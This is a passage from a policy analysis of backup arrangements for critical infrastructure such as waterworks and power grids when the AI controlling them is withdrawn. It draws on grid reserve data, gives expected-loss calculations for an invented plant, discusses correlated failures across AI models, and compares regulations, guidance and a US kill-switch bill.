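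PJM has two kinds of 10-minute reserve, one from providers already connected to the grid and one from providers that are not. An offline generator that can start in 10 minutes meets the same deadline as a connected one, even though it resembles a cold standby, and it sells its readiness for less than half the price. Both kinds of reserve must also be able to keep going for at least 30 minutes. The European Union similarly sets a minimum activation time for batteries and other sources with limited energy, according to ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators.

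Paying for standby capacity does not guarantee that it will respond when needed. Synchronized reserve is the closest of PJM's reserves to a hot standby, but in events longer than 10 minutes it delivered an average of only 58.2% of the scheduled power in 2024 and 78.3% in 2025. Monitoring Analytics attributes an improvement to a change in the signal that PJM sends to generators, and part of the remaining shortfall to communications and modelling problems. The generators may therefore have been ready but not properly instructed to respond. An AI withdrawal could fail in the same way if a fault prevents the switch to a working fallback.

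PJM has responded since May 2023 by raising its reserve requirement from 100% to 130% of the largest single loss it plans for, which Monitoring Analytics considers inappropriate. At the 2025 delivery rate of 78.3%, the higher requirement would provide about 102% of that loss. At the 2024 rate it would provide only 76%. Buying extra reserve works for PJM because it has many generators and usually only some of them fall short. A plant with one fallback controller can't add a partial margin this way, so it has to make that controller more reliable.

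By PJM's figures, providers of synchronized reserve pay little for falling short. According to Kimmel (2026), in *2025 Fourth Quarter Synchronized Reserve Performance*, penalties for 2025 came to $3.2 million, about 2% of what the reserve cost. In events of at least 10 minutes, generators delivered 74% of their assigned power, and customers who had agreed to cut their demand delivered 84%. Kimmel's *2026 Second Quarter Synchronized Reserve Performance* lists one event of that length in the first half of 2026, on 1 March. Providers delivered 72% of what PJM called for that day, as Romero Luna and Hyatt (2026) found in *March 1, 2026 Synchronized Reserve Performance Inquiry Results*.

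PJM can often make up the difference from generators it has not paid to stand by. During one event in November 2025, providers with an assignment supplied 2,254 megawatts, and generators without one added another 2,197. A waterworks that loses its AI may have no unassigned crew nearby to fill in.

Norway has a separate reserve for rare events. Statnett, the national grid operator, contracted 800 megawatts for severe situations from March 2025 and did not use any of it that year, according to its *Report on balancing 2026* (2026). The contracts still reduced the amount of standard reserve that Statnett had to buy.

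### Putting one fallback behind another

Grid reserves also work in sequence. In Belgium, Elia's *Activation for balancing* requires the fastest reserve to be fully active within 30 seconds and the next within 5 minutes. In North America, a standard approved by the US energy regulator, FERC (2017), gives grid operators 15 minutes to bring supply and demand back into balance. They then have up to 90 minutes to restore the reserve they used, according to a 2015 draft of NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard*. A plant's automatic controller could similarly take over first, followed by its crew.

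A second fallback can also cover for the first one's failure. Suppose the plant in the example keeps both the warm and the cold fallback, for €300,000 a year, and starts preparing both as soon as it withdraws the AI. If their failures are independent, the expected loss is

0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 11.84 = €0.78 million

The cold fallback adds €50,000 a year and saves €0.59 million per withdrawal, so it is worth adding if withdrawals happen more often than about once in 12 years. The pair is cheaper than hot standby up to about 1.1 withdrawals a year. A 70% fallback can therefore be a good second line even if it would be a poor choice by itself.

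The saving from adding a cold fallback depends on the warm and cold fallbacks failing independently. If half of the warm fallback's failures came from something that also disabled the cold one, such as the loss of a shared power supply or the absence of a retired engineer whom both need, the expected loss would be €1.08 million. The cold fallback would then be worth adding only if withdrawals happened more often than about once in six years.

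### When everyone needs help at once

Several utilities can save money by sharing a fallback, as long as they rarely need it at the same time. Suppose 20 water utilities share crews who can run a waterworks by hand. If each utility needs help 5% of the time, and their problems are independent, three crews are enough about 98% of the time. But if all 20 rely on the same AI model, one order can withdraw it everywhere, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June 2026, and all 20 need a crew at once. If a crew needs three days to get one waterworks running before moving to the next, the last two utilities wait 18 days for a crew to arrive.

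The percentage of time with enough crews can hide this danger. If all 20 utilities need help together 5% of the time and none needs it otherwise, each still needs help 5% of the time. Three crews are then enough 95% of the time, which seems only slightly worse than 98%. However, the average number of utilities left waiting rises from about 0.02 to 0.85, about 45 times as many. A group planning shared help should therefore ask how many members could go without it at the worst moment.

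NERC's *Disturbance Control Standard*, which applies to grid operators in North America, lets them form groups to share reserves. It requires enough reserve to cover the most severe single loss. If several losses close together exceed that amount, the operator is exempt from the normal recovery requirement. This is reasonable for generator failures, which usually happen separately. But withdrawing one AI model from many plants causes many losses at once, so a reserve sized for the largest plant would be far too small.

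A simultaneous withdrawal would also make each fallback worse, because many customers would need the same repair firms, generator hire companies and retired operators at once. If this doubled the outage after a failed start to 480 hours, the warm fallback's expected loss would rise from €1.37 million to €2.57 million, with the same equipment and start probability. A utility that normally buys water from its neighbour might also be unable to do so, because the neighbour could have none to spare.

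Each utility may still have good reasons to choose the same model. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker even though the resulting joint failures leave society worse off. Shelby points out that a financial firm can't tell from its own records how many others depend on its AI provider. The 20 utilities could reduce the risk by telling one another which models they use.

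Spreading the utilities across several suppliers would help only if there were at least seven, so that any one withdrawal affected no more than three utilities, one for each crew. With four suppliers, each serving five utilities, a single withdrawal would leave two utilities without a crew. Even with seven suppliers, an order covering a whole class of models could affect all the utilities. For an essential service, it is probably simpler for each utility to have its own basic fallback and use the shared crews to improve on it.

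### A second AI as the fallback

Switching to another AI, either one from a second supplier or an earlier version of the same model, might be the quickest way to recover full service. The replacement might come close to normal performance, whereas a conventional controller may deliver less or use more energy. An earlier version also has a record at the plant, though the equipment may have changed since it was last in control.

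Whether the substitute is available depends on why the operator withdrew the first AI. The comparison below is inferred from how each substitute would work.

| Cause of withdrawal | Earlier version, same supplier | Second AI supplier | Non-learned fallback on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's servers fail | Only if it runs elsewhere | Yes, unless both use the same cloud | Yes |
| Supplier retires the model | Perhaps for a time | Yes | Yes |
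| Order against one model | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| Order against a class of models | Probably not | Probably not | Yes |
| Flaw in the model | Only if the flaw is new | Only if the models do not share it | Yes |
| Attack on the plant's AI platform | No, if it uses the platform | No, if it uses the platform | Yes, if wired separately |

"Yes" means only that the cause does not remove the fallback. A non-learned controller with hidden faults could still fail to start.

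No study appears to have measured how often different AI plant controllers share faults, but research on language models gives some reason for concern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made forecasts on 568 questions whose answers later became known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The paper suggests that the models learned from much of the same internet text, although some of the questions may also have leaked into their training data.

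Choosing the best available second model may not prevent shared failures. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when their makers and designs differed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out that shared errors matter especially for layered protection, which relies on its parts failing under different conditions.

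Research on programming has measured how much protection shared errors remove. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes work by Nogueira and colleagues, who tested twelve language models on 224 problems. Combining five models' programs by majority vote gave less than half of the improvement in reliability that independent errors would have allowed. Using different models still helped, so a second model is better than a copy of the first. But plant controllers are not language models, and two that learned from the same plant's records might share more blind spots than the tested models did, or fewer.

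Switching between AI suppliers may be getting cheaper. In HostingAdvice's *AI Became Mission-Critical Fast; Now It Needs Redundancy to Survive*, the head of Fusion Risk Management, which sells resilience software, claims that his firm's cost of supporting several AI platforms fell by about 99% in six months, though he also says that most businesses cannot yet switch. His figure is a vendor's estimate for office software. In a plant, engineers would still have to test the second AI on the physical process, and cheaper software does little to shorten that work.

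In the invented plant, a second AI fits best as the first fallback, with a non-learned warm fallback behind it. Suppose that the second AI can take over at once and works 99% of the time when it is available, but that 30% of withdrawals have a cause that removes it too. It then starts successfully in 0.7 × 0.99, or about 69%, of withdrawals. As the only fallback, it has an expected loss of €7.2 million per withdrawal, about five times that of the slower warm fallback alone. With the warm fallback behind it, the expected loss drops to about €0.42 million, provided that staff discover at once when the second AI is unusable.

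It therefore makes sense to use the second AI to keep output high through the more ordinary outages, and the non-learned fallback when no AI is available or trusted. Under the framework's Tier 2, another AI and a non-AI method count as equally good ways out of dependence, though Shelby asks firms to assess reliance on each provider separately. For a critical plant, an AI that only another AI could replace should be placed closer to Tier 1, because a single order or shared flaw could remove both.

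## What regulators and official guidance require

Regulators can require a minimum level of readiness, so an operator's cheapest standby tier may not be legal. Few regulators set such a minimum for AI. Most binding rules on backup service do not mention AI, and the binding laws on AI cover how to stop a system but barely address what should run the process afterwards. The official documents that cover both subjects are voluntary.

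### Backup control centres for power grids

EOP-008, a NERC standard for the loss of a grid control centre, is one of the few binding rules that set numerical requirements for a fallback. Under WECC's *Loss of Control Center Functionality*, the version that took effect in British Columbia in 2020, a grid operator has at most two hours to bring its backup fully into service and must plan how to manage the risk to the grid in the meantime. Version 2 of the standard appears to be current, since the New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board, a Canadian regulator, still includes it in its *Reliability Standards*, a list with entries from 2026.

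The operator must test the plan once a year, record how long the switchover takes, and then run on the backup for at least two continuous hours. The backup needs enough monitoring, control, logging and alarms to meet every reliability standard that applies to the main centre. The rule therefore limits switchover time and, in effect, requires full capacity for the control room's own functions. It doesn't set a required probability that the backup will start, and with only one test a year, a fault could go unnoticed for months.

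Endurance gets much less attention. A two-hour test covers less than half a percent of a 19-day withdrawal, and an outage of the main centre could last far longer. Operators who expect to be without one of their two centres for more than six months have six months to submit a plan for restoring it. They may have no backup in the meantime, because the standard waives the backup requirement during unplanned outages so that operators don't have to build a third centre.

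The standard would probably only partly protect a grid operator that lost an AI system. The two control centres must not depend on each other, but both could use the same AI model from an outside supplier. The operator might well comply, since neither centre would depend on the other, but a single order could remove the AI from both. The withdrawal might also not count as the loss of a control centre if staff still had their screens and could send commands. Both points are inferences from the standard's wording, which does not mention AI.

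### Impact tolerances in UK finance

UK financial regulators specify the result and let the firm choose the method. A bank, insurer or payment company must identify the services whose loss would cause intolerable harm to customers or endanger the financial system. For each service, it must set an impact tolerance, which is the maximum tolerable disruption and must include a time limit. Since 31 March 2025, firms have had to be able to stay within these tolerances in severe but plausible scenarios. They must also test whether they can.

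A rule of this kind applies whether a payment fails because of ransomware, a broken chiller or an order against an AI supplier, since the effect on the customer is the same. The rule also lets firms trade the four measures of readiness against one another. With a tolerance of eight hours, a firm could pay for a fallback that starts at once, or use a slower one that is more likely to work. The AI Resilience Framework, described earlier, starts from these tolerances.

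However, firms set their own tolerances, and a firm that sets a generous one has to do little to meet it. Regulators can challenge the choice, but only if they notice the problem. The rule also doesn't require a fallback that works without AI. A firm could plan to switch to a second supplier's model and stay within its tolerance in every scenario it tested, but still lose both models if an order withdrew the whole class of models.

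The tolerances do not apply to waterworks or power stations. A similar rule for water might allow no more than 5% of households to be without supply for longer than 12 hours (an invented example). The utility could comply by buying a faster fallback or by building a larger reservoir, which would lengthen the time budget. A rule that required "hot standby" would remove that choice and might make the utility pay for speed it did not need.

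### What AI laws say about stopping

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk system "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. Perez points out that the Act neither defines a safe state nor explains how to reach one. In a chemical plant, for example, stopping the AI may leave a feed valve open at its last position, so the process could still be in danger even though the software had halted safely.

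Under Article 15 of the EU AI Act, robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans, so a backup is only one option. Under Article 26, an organisation must suspend a high-risk system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk, even if staff have followed the supplier's instructions. The Act can therefore oblige a water company to withdraw its AI without obliging it to have a replacement ready. Other EU law partly fills this gap. For example, the NIS2 cybersecurity directive requires operators of essential services to plan for business continuity, though it has no specific rule for AI withdrawal.

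In critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers only AI safety components used to manage road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. An AI system that only lowers a pumping station's electricity bill may fall outside the category, even if the town would run short of water without the system.

The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for critical infrastructure and similar uses. A utility should check the consolidated text before relying on either date.

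Outside Europe, the law requires even less. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, is among the clearest. After a serious incident, developers and providers must correct, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can order a suspension.

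Each of these powers is another way a plant could lose the AI it relies on. If a country strengthens its regulator's power to halt AI and changes nothing else, its water supply could become less secure. The power to stop a dangerous system is clearly useful, so this is an argument for passing the two kinds of rule together.

### Voluntary guidance on leaving the AI

The joint guidance that US, Australian and other agencies published in December 2025 comes closest to describing a fallback for AI in operational technology. CISA and its partners ask operators to ensure every AI-enabled process can "revert to traditional automation or manual" control. They also ask operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output is no longer accurate or safe enough, and to explain in their safety and incident plans how to bypass or replace the AI. Those instructions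 matter more than the thresholds when someone outside the operator's organization orders the AI's withdrawal.

Many suppliers now build AI into ordinary control equipment. The agencies advise buyers to agree with suppliers on when AI features can be switched off, and to keep control of the switch. They also suggest asking whether the product can run on site without a constant connection to the supplier. A plant that skips these questions may be unable to withdraw an AI without removing the device that contains it, which could lengthen a switchover from seconds to days.

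To counter the loss of manual skills they warn about, the agencies advise operators to write procedures for AI-related work and train staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a temperature probe, a voltage reading or their own senses. They argue that keeping people involved in decisions also helps maintain their training. They do not say how often a crew should run the plant by hand.

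The document imposes no requirements and calls any action under it voluntary. It sets no figure for any of the four measures. Its worked example, an invented AI that predicts generator failures, has targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs, but no target for the fallback. That may be reasonable for a system that only advises on maintenance, but an operator who copied the example for an AI that moves valves would have a business case that included the savings without the cost of keeping the fallback ready.

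### Three months without outside connections

*CI Fortify* (2025), advisory guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, encourages operators to be able to isolate their vital control systems from the internet and all other networks for three months while maintaining critical services. A US version, also advisory, followed in May 2026 and recommends isolated operation lasting weeks to months.

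The Australian document is a response to cyberattacks by other states, not to AI withdrawal. But isolation would cut a plant off from any AI that runs in the cloud, so an operator who met the target would also be ready to lose that AI for three months, almost five times as long as Anthropic's customers were without Fable.

An AI installed inside the isolated network is another matter. It would keep running throughout the exercise, and the plant could pass without anyone having controlled the process by hand. To test for withdrawal as well, the operator would have to switch off the local AI during at least part of the drill. (This, too, is an inference.)

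The agency expects isolation to break some business processes, which staff would have to complete manually. It also asks operators to be able to rebuild their vital systems completely, using tested offline copies of software and settings and stored spare equipment that crews can reach quickly. The rebuilt system may do much less than the normal one. Operators should put critical services first even if others suffer, so the target for degraded capacity is to keep those services running, with no percentage specified.

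Staffing could make three months very hard to achieve, and the agency acknowledges that some operators may struggle at first. The plant described earlier has ten employees and needs four on shift to run by hand. Running that way for 90 days would take 8,640 hours of work. Ten people working 60-hour weeks could supply about 7,710, if they could keep up that pace throughout. The plant would have to find more staff, simplify its process or accept a lower level of service.

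### A US bill on shutting AI down

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large AI developers to maintain the means to shut their systems down. It covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if the system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. After a serious incident, such as one that kills ten people or causes $100 million of damage, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to act. A developer that defied the order would risk a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

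Under one clause, the Secretary would have to consider, when writing the rules, whether to require developers to be able to move an operation that depends on the AI "to a backup system or an earlier version". The Secretary would also have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The clause does not itself require a backup, or say how fast, reliable or long-lasting one should be.

The duty to warn customers is weak as well. The developer would have to tell operators and users about an order "to the extent practicable", with no minimum notice. It could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. A waterworks that used the AI through a contractor might first learn of the order when the AI stopped.

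Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the official House record. It had one cosponsor and went to the subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. Congress had not enacted it by early October, when Perez reviewed it. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, addressed the same concern and would have required developers to consider the damage a shutdown might do to critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

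### A legal minimum for service without AI

Perez argues that no existing continuity law or AI instrument obliges a hospital, bank or utility to keep essential services going when it loses its AI. The examples are mainly American: the security rule for health records, two NERC standards on cyber incidents and recovery, and the handbook that US bank examiners use. They require emergency plans and recovery targets, but none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

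Some rules would penalize an operator for a long interruption, but none of them requires a non-learned fallback. The UK's impact tolerances come closest to contradicting Perez's claim, because they would apply to a bank that lost its AI, but the bank is allowed to use a second AI as its fallback. EOP-008 does not refute the claim either, for the reasons given above.

Perez proposes a new duty to sustain a defined minimum of service during an AI-related interruption, which might be enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. Each sector would have its own rules, because interruptions do more harm in some sectors than in others. The supervising authority would also need a plan for working without the systems it might order others to stop. The FAA's coverage rule for its radio beacons shows that a regulator can define such a minimum precisely.

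| Instrument | Status | Switchover time | Start probability | Degraded capacity | Endurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EOP-008 (WECC) | Binding on grid operators | 2 hours at most | Yearly test, no figure | Enough to meet all reliability standards | 2 hours in the test |
| UK impact tolerances | Binding on financial firms | Limited by the firm's own tolerance | Scenario tests, no figure | Limited by the firm's own tolerance | Limited by the firm's own tolerance |
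| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Law; start date disputed | None | None | None | None |
| Joint guidance (CISA) | Voluntary | None | None | None | None |
| CI Fortify (Australian Signals Directorate) | Voluntary | "Rapidly", no figure | Tested backups, no figure | Critical services | 3 months |
| H.R. 9917 (U.S. House of Representatives) | Bill | None | None | None | None |
| Minimum service (Perez) | Proposal | None | None | A minimum for each sector | The length of the interruption |

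The cells for start probability contain no numbers. Regulators may be right not to set a number, because an operator with one fallback and one test a year would need decades of results to show that the fallback worked 95% of the time. A rule could instead specify how often to test, what the test must include, and how soon staff must repair any fault they find.

A legal minimum would also affect how quickly the fallback has to take over. In the earlier example of the full reservoir, the town had 4,800 cubic metres above its firefighting reserve and used 1,200 an hour, so the fallback had four hours. Suppose the law required only 40% of normal supply in an emergency, and the utility needed two hours to cut demand to that level. The town would use 2,400 cubic metres in those two hours and 480 an hour after that. The remaining 2,400 would last another five hours, so the fallback would have seven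 hours in all.

A crew that needed six hours would be too slow under a duty to provide normal service, but fast enough under the 40% minimum. A lower minimum can therefore allow a utility to use cold standby instead of warm. The extra time depends on customers using less water. A minimum that looks sufficient on average could also leave a hospital or a hilltop district with none, so the sector's rules would have to specify which customers receive the 40%.

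Perez would also require a clearly marked manual control on equipment that an AI agent operates, so that anyone present could start a safe stop without a password or technical knowledge. This is simple on an escalator, but in a chemical plant the control would have to start the whole shutdown sequence.

### Who should pay

A minimum-service duty would make owners pay for protection that mostly benefits other people. In the hypothetical plant used earlier to compare the tiers, with one withdrawal every ten years, warm standby costs an owner who bears a tenth of the losses about €95,000 a year more than cold standby, but it costs society as a whole about €847,000 a year less. A rule requiring warm standby, or a subsidy of a little over €95,000 a year, would lead the owner to choose it.

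A regulated utility would probably pass the cost of standby on to its customers. Warm standby costs €200,000 a year more to maintain than cold, which is €2 per household for a utility that serves 100,000 homes and €100 for one that serves 2,000. Smaller plants cost somewhat less to keep ready, but even a village waterworks needs someone who can run it at night. A uniform rule would therefore be hardest on the utilities with the least money and the fewest spare staff. H.R. 9917 would make the cost to small businesses a factor in deciding which AI companies it covers, but it has no comparable provision for small utilities that use AI.

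Another objection is that expensive fallbacks would discourage useful AI. An AI that saves €150,000 a year is a poor investment if its fallback costs €250,000. In the example, giving up the AI would be right, because the risk of withdrawal costs society more than the AI saves. It might not be right if the AI also prevented accidents or burst pipes, since a strict rule would remove that protection too. Regulators would need evidence on both the risk of withdrawal and the harm the AI prevents, and very little exists on withdrawals.

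They also have to decide when to stop adding protection, as the UK's air traffic review did when it accepted that a large manual fallback was not justified. Requiring a minimum service level close to normal would probably be wasteful if withdrawals are rare, especially where people can tolerate reduced service for some days.

There is a good case for making the AI supplier pay when its own flaw causes the withdrawal or when it retires a product early. Buyers could write this into contracts, along with the notice period and the right to keep running a local copy for a time. Making the supplier pay is harder to justify when a government orders a working model off the market for national security, as happened in June 2026, because the order is meant to benefit the public. Under H.R. 9917, penalties would go to the government, and a plant that lost its AI would get no compensation. Money paid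 afterwards would not keep the water running, so somebody has to fund the fallback in advance.

The remaining option is for taxpayers to pay. In *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a RAND commentary, Price (2026) calls on US state and federal policymakers to preserve human skills in critical sectors. This would probably require programmes to train workers, record their knowledge and keep their skills in use, which Price compares to building a reserve force.

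Price's main example is COBOL, an old programming language that many government systems still use but few people now learn. When unemployment surged at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, US states had to call programmers out of retirement to keep benefit payments going. Public funding makes most sense for skills like this, which no single employer has enough reason to maintain. Young people may also avoid a trade they expect AI to take over, as Price notes, and a utility cannot solve that problem by running quarterly drills.

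If owners expect the state to send a publicly funded crew, they have less reason to keep their own. The public reserve would also have to be big enough to serve many plants at once. One reasonable split would be for each owner to pay for a basic fallback on site, and for the state to pay for training and for crews who could keep that fallback running longer.

*Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper on AI in US critical infrastructure (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), urges governments and companies to adopt safeguards now, before changing course becomes prohibitively expensive. It compares the present with the 1990s, when utilities began to connect their systems to the internet and took on cyber risks that they still struggle with. It also argues that the boom in AI investment is strong enough to cover the cost. That is plausible for the large AI companies, but much of the money belongs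 to them rather than to utilities. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, published in November 2026 by the OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group, makes 18 recommendations to Congress and the administration and argues that keeping services running should be a central aim of US policy on AI security. Its main concern is attackers who use AI.

The argument for acting early is strongest at installation, when the old controller is still connected, the people who know it still work there, and the buyer can still refuse to sign the contract. A utility that scraps the old controller and has to provide a fallback five years later must design, install and test a new one on a plant that its staff may no longer know how to run by hand.
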